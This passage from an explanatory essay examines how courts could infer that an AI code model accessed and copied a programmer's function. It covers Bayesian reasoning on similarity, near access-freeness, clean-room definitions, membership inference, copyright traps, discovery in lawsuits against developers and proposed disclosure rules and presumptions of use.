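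The presumption in the second row can fail if technical safeguards, such as an output filter, ensure that the system won't reproduce expression from its training data. Some thought a filter could show only that the user wasn't careless, and that reliance would remain. They seem to be right about any match that has actually appeared, because if `is_newer` got past the filter, the filter is poor evidence that the function came from somewhere other than the training data.

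An earlier government committee had discussed the same problem in 2017. Ueno recounts its worry that if a model's output never counted as reliance, people would use AI to get around copyright, or copy by hand and claim they had used AI. But if access were always enough to establish reliance, independent creation would no longer work as a defence. One suggestion was to find reliance only where the model had kept a work's expression, and not where training had broken the work down into abstract parameters. This test is close to asking whether the model memorised the work.

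Japanese law may also treat forgetting more leniently than the court did in *Bright Tunes*. Ueno writes that a person who once heard a work but has completely forgotten it may not have relied on it. A model that trained on a function without memorising it is in a similar position, which is a reason not to make the presumption too strong.

### How a function can reach a model

The simplest way for a model to gain access to code is through the original file, which need not be public. Meeus and colleagues note that AI developers increasingly train on users' coding sessions, so an employee who opens a confidential file in a coding assistant could be giving a later model access to it.

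The second route is a copy in another repository. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accounts for such copies with a graph that has an arrow from each work to every work derived from it in a way that matters to copyright. A dataset gives access to a work if it contains the work itself or any work its arrows point to. For `is_newer`, those derived works could include a fork, a version with renamed variables or a translation into JavaScript.

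The model can also see the function while it works, through the prompt, an open file or a web search. The last row of the Japanese table doesn't account for web searches. Under the guidance, a match is treated as a coincidence if the user didn't know the function and the model hadn't trained on it, but the model could have found the function in a web search.

A model can behave very differently depending on whether it learned to copy a text from its context or memorised it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes an experiment with secret codes planted in fine-tuning data. When a code was visible in the context during training, the model learned to copy it from there. After training, it always gave a new code if the researchers put one in the context, and it showed no sign of having memorised the original if they hid the code. When the researchers hid the code from the context during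 training, the model memorised it exactly, even at a low dose.

These were artificial codes in a controlled experiment, but the same check would work on a function. A tester could rerun the session without the file and with web search turned off. If the model still writes `spare = 17` and misspells "version" in the same place, the function is probably in the weights. If it doesn't, the context is a more likely source, although the model might have memorised the function and need a different prompt to reproduce it. For factual copying, it makes no difference whether the function came from the weights or the context.

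### When the model has seen everything

If a court assumes that any large model has trained on all public code, it will find access whether the model copied `is_newer` or wrote it independently, so access can't help the court tell which happened. Evidence of access was useful against Cole Porter because there were many songs he might never have heard.

In Chiba-Okabe's formula, the probability of access is then always 1, so everything depends on how likely copying is given access and the similarity.

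A match on an ordinary function can be quite unlikely to be a copy. Meeus and colleagues found match rates for Python functions of 1.6% for the model that had trained on them and 1.2% for the earlier version. If the later model would still write 1.2% of the functions independently, and only the additional 0.4% are copies, then a quarter of its matches are copies (0.4 out of 1.6), so the plaintiff would lose on an ordinary function even if the developer admitted training on it.

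A presumption of reliance could reverse this result. If courts presume reliance whenever a work was in the training data, and all public code was in the training data, the defendant has to disprove copying every time the model writes something similar, as the 2017 committee feared.

No model is trained on all existing code. A function published after training ended can't be in the weights, and one that never left a private server probably isn't. Some public functions appear once in the training data and others thousands of times. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so even if there was access in every case, a court can still learn something from how often the code appeared.

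### When nobody knows what the model has seen

If the developer hasn't disclosed the training data, similarity has to show both that the model had access to the function and that it copied the function. Posner's argument in *Ty v. GMA* allows this when the similarity is striking, and Bayes' rule shows how striking it has to be.

Let $A$ mean that the model had access to the function and $S$ that its output matches. Bayes' rule for the odds is

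$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(\text{no } A \mid S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{no } A)} \times \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid \text{no } A)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of access before anyone considers the match. The second is how many times more likely the match is with access than without it.

Without its oddities, `is_newer` would be just a routine function. With Meeus and colleagues' rates as stand-ins, the match would then be 1.6/1.2, or about 1.33, times as likely with access as without it. If the court initially thought access was 50% likely, the match would raise the odds of access from 1 to 1.33, and the probability only to 57%.

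Suppose the useless line and the misspelled comment are put back, and a model with access reproduces this version 1% of the time, while a model without access does so 0.001% of the time. These invented rates make the match 1,000 times as likely with access. A starting belief of 50% that the model had access rises to 99.9%. A starting belief of 5% rises to about 98%, because odds of 1 to 19 become odds of 1,000 to 19.

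The probability of copying is always somewhat lower than the probability of access, since a model with access might still have written the function independently. Call the starting belief in access $a$ and the second fraction in Bayes' rule $L$. If a model with access writes the function independently as often as one without it, and its other matches are copies, then

$$P(C \mid S) = \frac{a(L-1)}{1 + a(L-1)}$$

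where $C$ means copying. The table gives the results for both versions of the function:

| Starting belief in access | Routine version: access | Routine version: copying | Odd version: access | Odd version: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 57% | 14% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 98% | 98% |

Copying is more likely than not only when $L$ is greater than $1 + 1/a$. If access is certain, the match must be more than twice as likely with access as without it. If the prior probability of access is 50%, the match must be more than three times as likely, and if it is 5%, more than 21 times. Hiding the training data therefore helps a developer a great deal when the match is moderately unusual, but hardly at all when it is as unusual as the odd version of `is_newer`.

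### Where the rates come from

The calculation's accuracy depends on its two rates, which should both be for the same function, the same kind of prompt and a similar model. Meeus and colleagues averaged their rates over many functions and used prompts that quoted the original file. A user who asks for a function in plain English would probably get fewer matches, and the ratio between the two rates could also differ.

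The 1.2% may also overstate how often a model without access would produce a match, because the earlier version may have trained on some of the same code. If it had memorised much of that code, the true rate is lower, and a match is better evidence than the example suggests.

A very low rate of matches without access is hard to establish. Finding no matches among 10,000 unseen functions, as in the LiCoEval test, shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.03%. Confirming a rate below 0.001% would take about 300,000 functions without a match. If the rate is 0.03%, the odd version is only about 33 times as likely with access as without it, and a starting belief of 5% rises to 64%, compared with 98% if the rate is 0.001%.

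The starting belief needs evidence other than the match, because the match is already counted in the second fraction. A court might consider whether the repository was public before training ended, how many projects had copied it and what the developer has said about its sources.

The calculation also assumes that the oddities came from the plaintiff's code and not from an older project the plaintiff had copied. If the model could search the web, the rate for a model that didn't train on the function will include times when it found the function online.

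### One match from a hundred thousand answers

A match is weaker evidence if someone tried very hard to find it. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that generation is often partly random. A tester can therefore repeat a prompt until the model produces a match, then show the court only that output.

With more attempts, a match becomes more likely whether or not the model had access. With the invented rates for the odd version of `is_newer`, this is what a court should conclude if it hears only that the tester found a match, starting from a 5% belief in access:

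| Attempts | Chance of a match with access | Chance of a match without access | Belief in access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1% | 84% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 8% |

The answers that don't match are evidence too. If the model had access, about 1,000 of the 100,000 answers should match, compared with about one if it didn't. At these rates, finding exactly one match would be strong evidence against access, and finding 1,000 would be overwhelming evidence for it, so anyone who reports a match should also say how many answers they searched.

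The same problem arises when a company compares its whole codebase with thousands of outputs, or when many programmers test their own code and only the one who finds a match goes to court. It doesn't arise in the same way if the plaintiff came across the function in the defendant's product without looking for it, but a plaintiff with 50,000 functions still had 50,000 chances of a coincidental match.

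### Near access-freeness

A developer could also try to build a model whose output would be much the same whether or not it had trained on a particular work. In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed a mathematical condition for this, called near access-freeness. For every copyrighted work $c$, it compares the model $p$ with a "safe" model that had no access to $c$. In the version that Cohen restates, the model meets the condition if, for every prompt $x$ and output $y$,

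$$p(y \mid x) \leq 2^k \times \text{safe}_c(y \mid x)$$

A smaller $k$ means a stronger guarantee. If $k = 1$, the real model is at most twice as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. So if the safe model would almost never produce something similar to the work, neither would the real model.

Vyas and colleagues' main method divides the training data into two parts and trains a model on each. For each prompt, the combined system gives every possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these up to add up to 100%. Suppose `is_newer` is in the first part only. The first model gives it a probability of 40% and the second gives it 0.001%. Both models divide the rest among other functions in the same proportions. The lower probabilities add up to about 60%, so the combined system writes `is_newer` with a probability of 0.001%/0.6, or about 0.0017%.

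This works only if all copies of the function are in the same part. If a fork of the repository had ended up in the second part, both models might give `is_newer` a probability of 40%, and so would the combined system. GitHub has so many duplicate files that keeping all copies of each one in the same part would be a huge task, and near-copies would be even harder to find.

Chiba-Okabe works out what the condition would do to the inference from similarity to access. Write $F$ for the largest permitted ratio, which is $2^k$ above. A match can't be more than $F$ times as likely with access as without it, so Bayes' rule gives

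$$P(A \mid S) \leq \frac{Fa}{1 + a(F-1)}$$

where $a$ is again the belief in access before the match. If $F$ is 2, a starting belief of 5% can rise to at most 9.5%, however peculiar the match. Without the guarantee, the odd version of `is_newer` took the same starting belief to 98%. As $F$ approaches 1, similarity stops being evidence of access at all.

The bound is much less useful to a developer if other evidence of access is strong. Someone who starts out 95% sure of access will still be at least 95% sure after applying the bound, and their belief can rise to 97%. The bound has no effect if everyone already knows that the developer trained on all of GitHub.

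Chiba-Okabe also sees little reason why the guarantee should affect the next step, from access to copying. He and Cohen both cite Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann's legal objection that a defendant who copied from the plaintiff can't escape by showing that they would otherwise have copied from somebody else. The rarity of matches doesn't help the defendant either. It is reassuring to someone deciding whether to use the model, but a court already has two matching functions in front of it.

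His main objection is ethical. A developer could train on a work without permission and use near access-freeness to make sure nobody could tell from the output. Researchers have been asking developers to be more open about training data, and near access-freeness would make it easier to be less open.

That is a fair objection, but asserting the guarantee in court would not be enough. Someone would have to check that the system met the condition for the plaintiff's work, probably by examining how the developer divided the training data, and this could reveal the information the guarantee was meant to keep hidden.

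### How the guarantee can fail

The limit applies to one answer at a time. If $F$ is 2, a set of ten answers can be up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely with access as without it. A ratio that high would raise a 5% belief in access to 98%.

Cohen proves that a user can exploit this to recover an entire training set. In a simple case, a safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, and a second model answers with the next bit of its training data. The second model gives the correct bit with probability 1 and the safe model gives it with probability 1/2, so the second model satisfies the condition with $k = 1$. But a user who keeps prompting the second model will get all of its training data. Recovering the text of `is_newer` this way would take about 2,800 prompts.

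Cohen's other counterexample needs only one prompt, which describes the work's ideas and quotes none of its expression. The first of the two models has a lookup table, and when a description fits one work in its data, it always outputs that work. The second model gives the work a tiny probability. The combined system takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each output, then scales the results up so that they sum to 1. Every output except the work gets zero, because the first model would never write it, so the combined system always produces the work.

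This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because their method lets $k$ vary with the prompt. When the two models disagree this completely, $k$ is very large and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Nobody would build a code model this way, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings. But a developer who cites the guarantee should have to disclose the value of $k$ for the prompt in the case and how many prompts the user tried.

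### A clean room for models

Cohen's alternative borrows from clean rooms such as Altai's. It compares the real situation with an imaginary one in which the developer removed the work, and everything derived from it, before training, and the same user worked with the resulting model. If the developer removed only the work itself, a model that learned `is_newer` from a fork would count as never having seen it.

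The definition covers everything the user does, including trying many prompts and editing the answers. It has two numbers:

- $\beta$ is the limit on the user's chance of producing something substantially similar to a protected work that is outside the clean room. A user who stays within this limit is "blameless".
- $\kappa$ is the limit on a blameless user's chance of producing something substantially similar to any protected work in the real situation.

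A training method is $(\kappa, \beta)$-clean if it keeps every blameless user's risk at or below $\kappa$. A user who pastes in a stranger's function and asks for a copy would do the same in the clean room, so the definition doesn't protect them. A user who asks for a way to compare version numbers would probably be blameless. If the model outputs `is_newer` to such users too often, its training method isn't clean under this definition. Accidental matches also count towards $\beta$, so $\beta$ can never be zero.

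Cohen proves that developers can meet the definition with differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one item can affect the model. The proof requires that no more than one item in the training data derive from any protected work. The risk is then at most about $e^{\varepsilon}N\beta$, plus a small term that depends on the privacy method, where $N$ is the number of protected works the data gives access to and $\varepsilon$ measures how much influence one item can have.

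This is a demanding standard. With 200,000 works and $\varepsilon = 5$, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs a $\beta$ of about three in a billion. (Cohen's own figure for this example is about one in a million, which doesn't fit his formula.) Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a $\beta$ between one in a million and one in a billion, but neither he nor the user can check.

The condition on the training data is even harder to meet for code. A single pasted copy of `is_newer` in the data would violate it for that function. Cohen considers meeting the condition hopeless for the enormous datasets used to train general models, but perhaps feasible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items.

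The definition is more useful as a statement of what a court would like to know. The best way to decide whether `is_newer` was copied is to compare the model with one trained on the same data minus the function and its descendants. Counterfactual memorisation uses the same idea, but researchers often remove only the exact passage, or compare with an earlier version of the model that may have been trained on a copy.

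Because nobody can check whether a user was blameless, Cohen proposes a simpler rule, under which the developer would pay for infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, whatever the user had typed. Experts for each side could examine the data to settle whether it appeared too often.

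## How can access be shown when the developer does not disclose the training data?

A programmer who suspects that a model was trained on their repository can look for evidence in the model itself, or ask a court to make the developer open its records. But tests on the model give weak evidence about a single file, and a US court may dismiss a claim if the programmer offers no facts about what was in the training data.

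### Membership inference

Membership inference means testing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text. For a text of $L$ tokens, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

A model's loss on a text is low when the model gives most of the tokens a high probability. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a tester who finds an unusually low loss on a text infers that the model has probably seen it. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) proposes using this test to check whether a model has already seen a programming assignment.

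But routine code like `is_newer` has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. A file that appears once among trillions of tokens changes the weights very little, so the difference in loss between predictable and unpredictable code can easily hide the effect of training.

Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model may have a low loss on it even if the text was not in the training data. Researchers have tried to correct for this by dividing the loss by the compressed size of the text, which is also small for repetitive text. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes other methods, which compare the model's output with that of a second model.

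*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods of detecting whether a model had seen a text in training, using OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The researchers made the seen and unseen texts as alike as they could. For code, the seen files had narrowly passed the OLMo developers' quality filter, which included a minimum number of GitHub stars, and the unseen files had narrowly failed it. The researchers also rejected an unseen file if 20% or more of its 13-token runs appeared anywhere in the training data.

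The results are AUC scores, which give the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The best method that needed no labelled examples was based on compression and averaged 0.68 over all kinds of text. On code, the methods averaged 0.56 for Python and 0.59 for Java, and even the more effective ones averaged only 0.59 and 0.64.

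A test that distinguishes files seen in training from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.59 gives very little evidence about any one file. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen files will correctly flag only about 9% of seen ones. A positive result would then raise a 50% belief in access to about 65%, and a negative result would lower it to about 49%.

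These code samples typically appeared only once in the training data, so a heavily forked library might be easier to detect. Repetition doesn't explain all the differences, though. Web pages that appeared nine times were harder to detect than a set of maths problems that appeared one and a half times on average.

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 for detecting whether a whole document was in the training data. Researchers often compare older texts that were in the training data with newer ones that were not, so a method can score well by detecting the age of the text. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, the AUCs of individual methods rose or fell by as much as 0.42. An expert witness who compares the plaintiff's code with badly chosen controls could therefore get almost any answer.

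A whole repository gives the tester more evidence than a single file. If the errors for different files were independent, averaging the scores of 100 files would raise an AUC of 0.59 to about 0.99. They won't be independent, because a programmer who writes very conventional code will do so in every file, and the whole repository will score as familiar even if the model was never trained on it.

To run this test, the tester needs the probability of each token. Many commercial services don't provide it for text that the user supplies, so an outsider may not be able to run the test.

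### Copyright traps

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to their maps to catch copiers, and Rural put fictitious listings in its telephone directory for the same reason. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried this on a language model. They worked with a team that was training a model with 1.3 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code.

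The researchers used another model to generate traps, which were strings of odd text 25, 50 or 100 tokens long, and inserted them at random places in public-domain books. Each book had its own trap, which appeared between once and 1,000 times. In some other books, the researchers instead repeated one of the book's own sentences. There were 7,500 such books in all. The researchers generated a second set of traps the same way but kept it out of the training data. The two sets therefore differed only by chance, which is hard to achieve with ordinary documents.

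Without traps, existing methods were hardly better than chance at identifying which books the model had seen. Traps repeated 100 times didn't help. Only long traps repeated 1,000 times worked, with an AUC of 0.75 for 100-token traps. If the scores again follow bell curves, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unused traps would detect about a quarter of those 100-token traps. Strange text made better traps than predictable text, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with 0.65.

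A thousand copies of a 100-token trap contain 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average length of the books. Few programmers would put that much nonsense in their comments, and a developer that removes repeated text from its training data might delete the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests making each copy slightly different. The copies could then get past a filter for exact repeats, and the model might still learn the original trap, as models did with Karpathy's post from altered versions.

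The experiment used a small model, and larger models usually memorise more, so a trap might need fewer repetitions today. A trap still can't help with code that a developer collected before the trap was added. If a trap does work, it is better evidence than a low loss on ordinary code, because the owner can generate thousands of unused traps for comparison. A working trap shows that the model trained on some copy of the repository, but not that any particular function in the model's output came from it.

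### A framework for both parts of the inference

Saha, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Access–Similarity Lens*, turn access and similarity into two mathematical games between a plaintiff and a developer.

In the access game, the developer flips a coin. On heads, the developer trains a model on data that includes the plaintiff's work or something containing its protected expression. On tails, the developer trains the model without any of that material. The plaintiff gets the model, the work and the rest of the training data, and has to say which way the coin fell. The plaintiff's method must detect access at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the time when it occurred, and make a false accusation at most a fraction $\beta$ of the time when it didn't.

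In the similarity game, the plaintiff tries to reconstruct the work using the model and some general information about the work, such as a description. The accusation succeeds if the reconstruction is sufficiently likely to be close enough to the original.

A developer can use the same numbers in its defence by proving that no method with a false-accusation rate of $\beta$ could detect access more often than $\alpha$, or that no method could reconstruct the work more often than some stated limit. Anyone can disprove the guarantee by finding a method that does better. Saha and colleagues consider this an advantage over near access-freeness. They extend Cohen's counterexamples to show that a model can be near access-free and still reveal both its access to a work and the work itself.

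Differential privacy can supply the guarantee. If the privacy settings are $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and cover all the related copies, the chance of detecting access is at most

$$\alpha = e^{\varepsilon}\beta + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 5$, a false-accusation rate of 0.1% and a negligible $\delta$, this limit is about 15%. If the false-accusation rate is 1%, the formula gives about 148%, which rules out nothing. In the experiments, models with $\varepsilon$ as high as 50 still resisted attacks better than unprotected ones, but this shows only that the attacks tested were less successful against them. The experiments used text and images, not code.

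The framework is less useful to a plaintiff who doesn't know the training data. In the access game, the plaintiff gets the whole training set except the disputed work and its relatives, and a secretive developer won't provide that data. The rates also refer to repeated training runs with and without the work, and nobody will train a large model repeatedly for one lawsuit.

A plaintiff could also win both games with a routine function like `is_newer` that the model would have written anyway, because the similarity game does not compare the model with one that never saw the work.

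### Inspection of training data and logs

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and sworn answers from the other, a process called discovery. This can let the plaintiff search the training data instead of relying on statistical guesses about access. In 2024, for example, OpenAI agreed to let authors' lawyers inspect its training data on a secured computer with no internet connection.

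The material a developer hands over in a lawsuit can be very large. In a case against the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, the defendants said they had handed over more than 40 terabytes about one family of models, which they compared to 10 billion pages. A programmer could search such material for the repository's name and for odd phrases like "shorter verison".

Plaintiffs don't always get all the training data they ask for. In a case against Google, they complained that the company had produced only some of its datasets, and that its witness could not or would not say whether the company had used The Pile, a well-known public collection. In August 2025, Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic "has refused to come clean" about which pirated books it had trained on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*.

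Logs of a model's output can show what ordinary users receive, which would answer the objection that a plaintiff's prompts were contrived. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in the New York cases, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. But even a sample that large can miss a rare function. If `is_newer` appears in one conversation in 100 million, the sample has an 82% chance of missing it.

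Courts also protect users' privacy. *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that the judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic refused to order the company to name the people who had used Claude to get lyrics. The publishers hadn't persuaded her that they needed the names.

### A claim dismissed over hidden data

A plaintiff must normally state a plausible claim before getting discovery, which can be difficult if the relevant facts are secret. *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, the case against Databricks and MosaicML, shows how much may depend on what the developer has published.

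MosaicML published a description of the training data for its MPT models. Joseph Saveri Law Firm, which represents the novelist Stewart O'Nan and other authors, says in *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement* that the description listed a dataset that included Books3, a collection of pirated books. The authors could therefore point to a specific source. Databricks published no such description for its later model, DBRX. An executive said only that the company had used "open data sets that the community knows".

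In June 2025 the authors added a claim that Databricks had trained DBRX on their books too. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed that claim on 19 August, while the claim over MPT continued. *Judge Breyer grants Mosaic ML's partial motion to dismiss copyright claims* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes his explanation that even an allegation based on belief needs some factual foundation, and that the authors had offered only conclusions about what Databricks used.

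Breyer had said that the plaintiffs could ask to amend their complaint if discovery on the surviving claims produced facts about Databricks. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion to Modify Scheduling Order* (2025), filed in November, quotes that statement. By then the plaintiffs had questioned eight witnesses and received several large batches of documents. They said this evidence supported a new claim, and Breyer let them file it in January 2026.

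Databricks tried to have this claim dismissed as well, arguing that the authors alleged copying only during early development of DBRX, not in the final training data. Breyer ruled in April 2026 that the complaint did connect the copying to DBRX (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2026). He couldn't decide at that stage how close the connection was, because that would depend on evidence. A hearing on whether either side can win without a trial is scheduled for 18 December 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*.

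The authors got their evidence about DBRX, whose training data was undisclosed, largely because MosaicML had been open about an earlier model. If they had sued over DBRX alone, they would have had no surviving claim to support a request for documents. This gives developers a reason to publish less about their models.

Databricks' argument about early development also matters for access, because a company may copy a repository for an experiment and then leave it out of the final training data. The company has then had access, but the released model may not have. The copying might infringe, but it would be weak evidence that the model's output came from the repository.

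Other rulings depend on how specific the allegations are. In September 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed claims over ten Google models because the plaintiffs hadn't connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) describes a ruling that authors had plausibly alleged that NVIDIA trained on books from pirate libraries. A programmer with a public repository may find it easier than a novelist to make an initial case for access, since developers have sometimes said that they train on public GitHub code. An output containing the misspelled comment from `is_newer` would also help show access.

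### What developers have to publish

Disclosure rules could give plaintiffs such facts before they sue. Three are especially relevant, though the TRAIN Act is still a proposal:

| Rule | What the developer has to reveal | Would it identify a repository? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The main public datasets, and the web domains it took the most from | Only indirectly |
| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of the datasets, with their sources or owners | Usually not |
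| TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress | Copies of the owner's works in the training data, or records that identify them | Yes |

The EU rule has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template asks larger companies for the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. All of GitHub would be one entry in that list, so the list wouldn't show which repositories were scraped. Dataset names may be more helpful. If a developer lists The Stack, a public collection of GitHub code, a programmer can look up whether it contains their repository. Finding it there would be good evidence of access, but not conclusive, because the developer may have filtered the dataset before training.

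California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material. Almost any large collection of code does, so the answer does little to show whether a particular programmer's work was included.

Under the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work could get a subpoena from a court clerk. This is the only one of the three designed to provide information about a particular work. The result would still depend on how well the developer could search its data for copies of the repository under other names.

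### Should courts presume use?

Some lawmakers want to go further and make the developer disprove use. The best-known proposal is a French bill that Senator Laure Darcos introduced in December 2025. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) explains that the bill would change the rules of evidence without creating a new intellectual property right.

Under the bill, a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if a clue in the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could then offer evidence that it hadn't used the work. In *Rightsholders gain a significantly stronger litigation position*, the British Copyright Council adds that the provider could show that its use was lawful, and expects developers to need detailed records of where their data came from.

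Szczepanski's *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works* (2026) reports that the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, gave the bill a generally favourable opinion in March 2026. The Senate passed it unanimously on 8 April. Music Business Worldwide's *A bill in France would force AI firms to prove they didn't* reports that 81 cultural and media organisations called on the National Assembly to debate it. But according to ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly*, the leaders of the Assembly's political groups removed the bill from the June calendar. That left rightsholders with the AI Act's disclosure rules, which don't shift the burden of proof.

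In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament also called for a rebuttable presumption, but one that would apply when a provider had failed to meet its transparency duties. The resolution isn't binding, and the Commission would have to propose a law. Under the TRAIN Act, a court could similarly presume copying if a developer didn't comply with the subpoena.

Rightsholders argue that only the developer knows what it trained on, so the developer should bear the risk if it cannot say what the data contained. This is persuasive when the developer has kept poor records or refuses to open them, but less so when it has searched honestly and found nothing, because proving that the data contains no fork of a repository could be nearly impossible.

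CCIA, the technology trade group, thinks the existing inference of copying from access and similarity is enough. It made this argument before the French bill existed, in Disruptive Competition Project's *Presumption of Copying in AI Training* (2024), which responded to US bills on watermarks and training records. In *Morford v. Cattelan* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit found that a work's ten years on an artist's public Facebook page were not enough to show access. But CCIA suggests that if a company systematically scrapes the web, a court could presume that it had copied anything on a public site. The company could answer with records of which sites it visited and when.

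This proposal is sensible, but it is closer to the rightsholders' position than CCIA implies. It would also reward good records and make the developer disprove use. It goes beyond the existing inference because it presumes a training copy without requiring any similar output. The main difference is that judges could decline to adopt it, whereas the French bill would bind them.

CCIA's version would cover a public repository but not private code that reached a model through an employee's coding assistant. It might not have helped the plaintiffs in the Databricks case either, since they alleged that their books came from pirated collections, not ordinary public websites. Under the French bill, a distinctive output might be enough to raise the presumption in either situation.

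Neither presumption would settle a dispute about output, because code for a routine function can match by coincidence even when access is certain. The case for presuming use is therefore much stronger for claims about training than for claims about the code a model writes.
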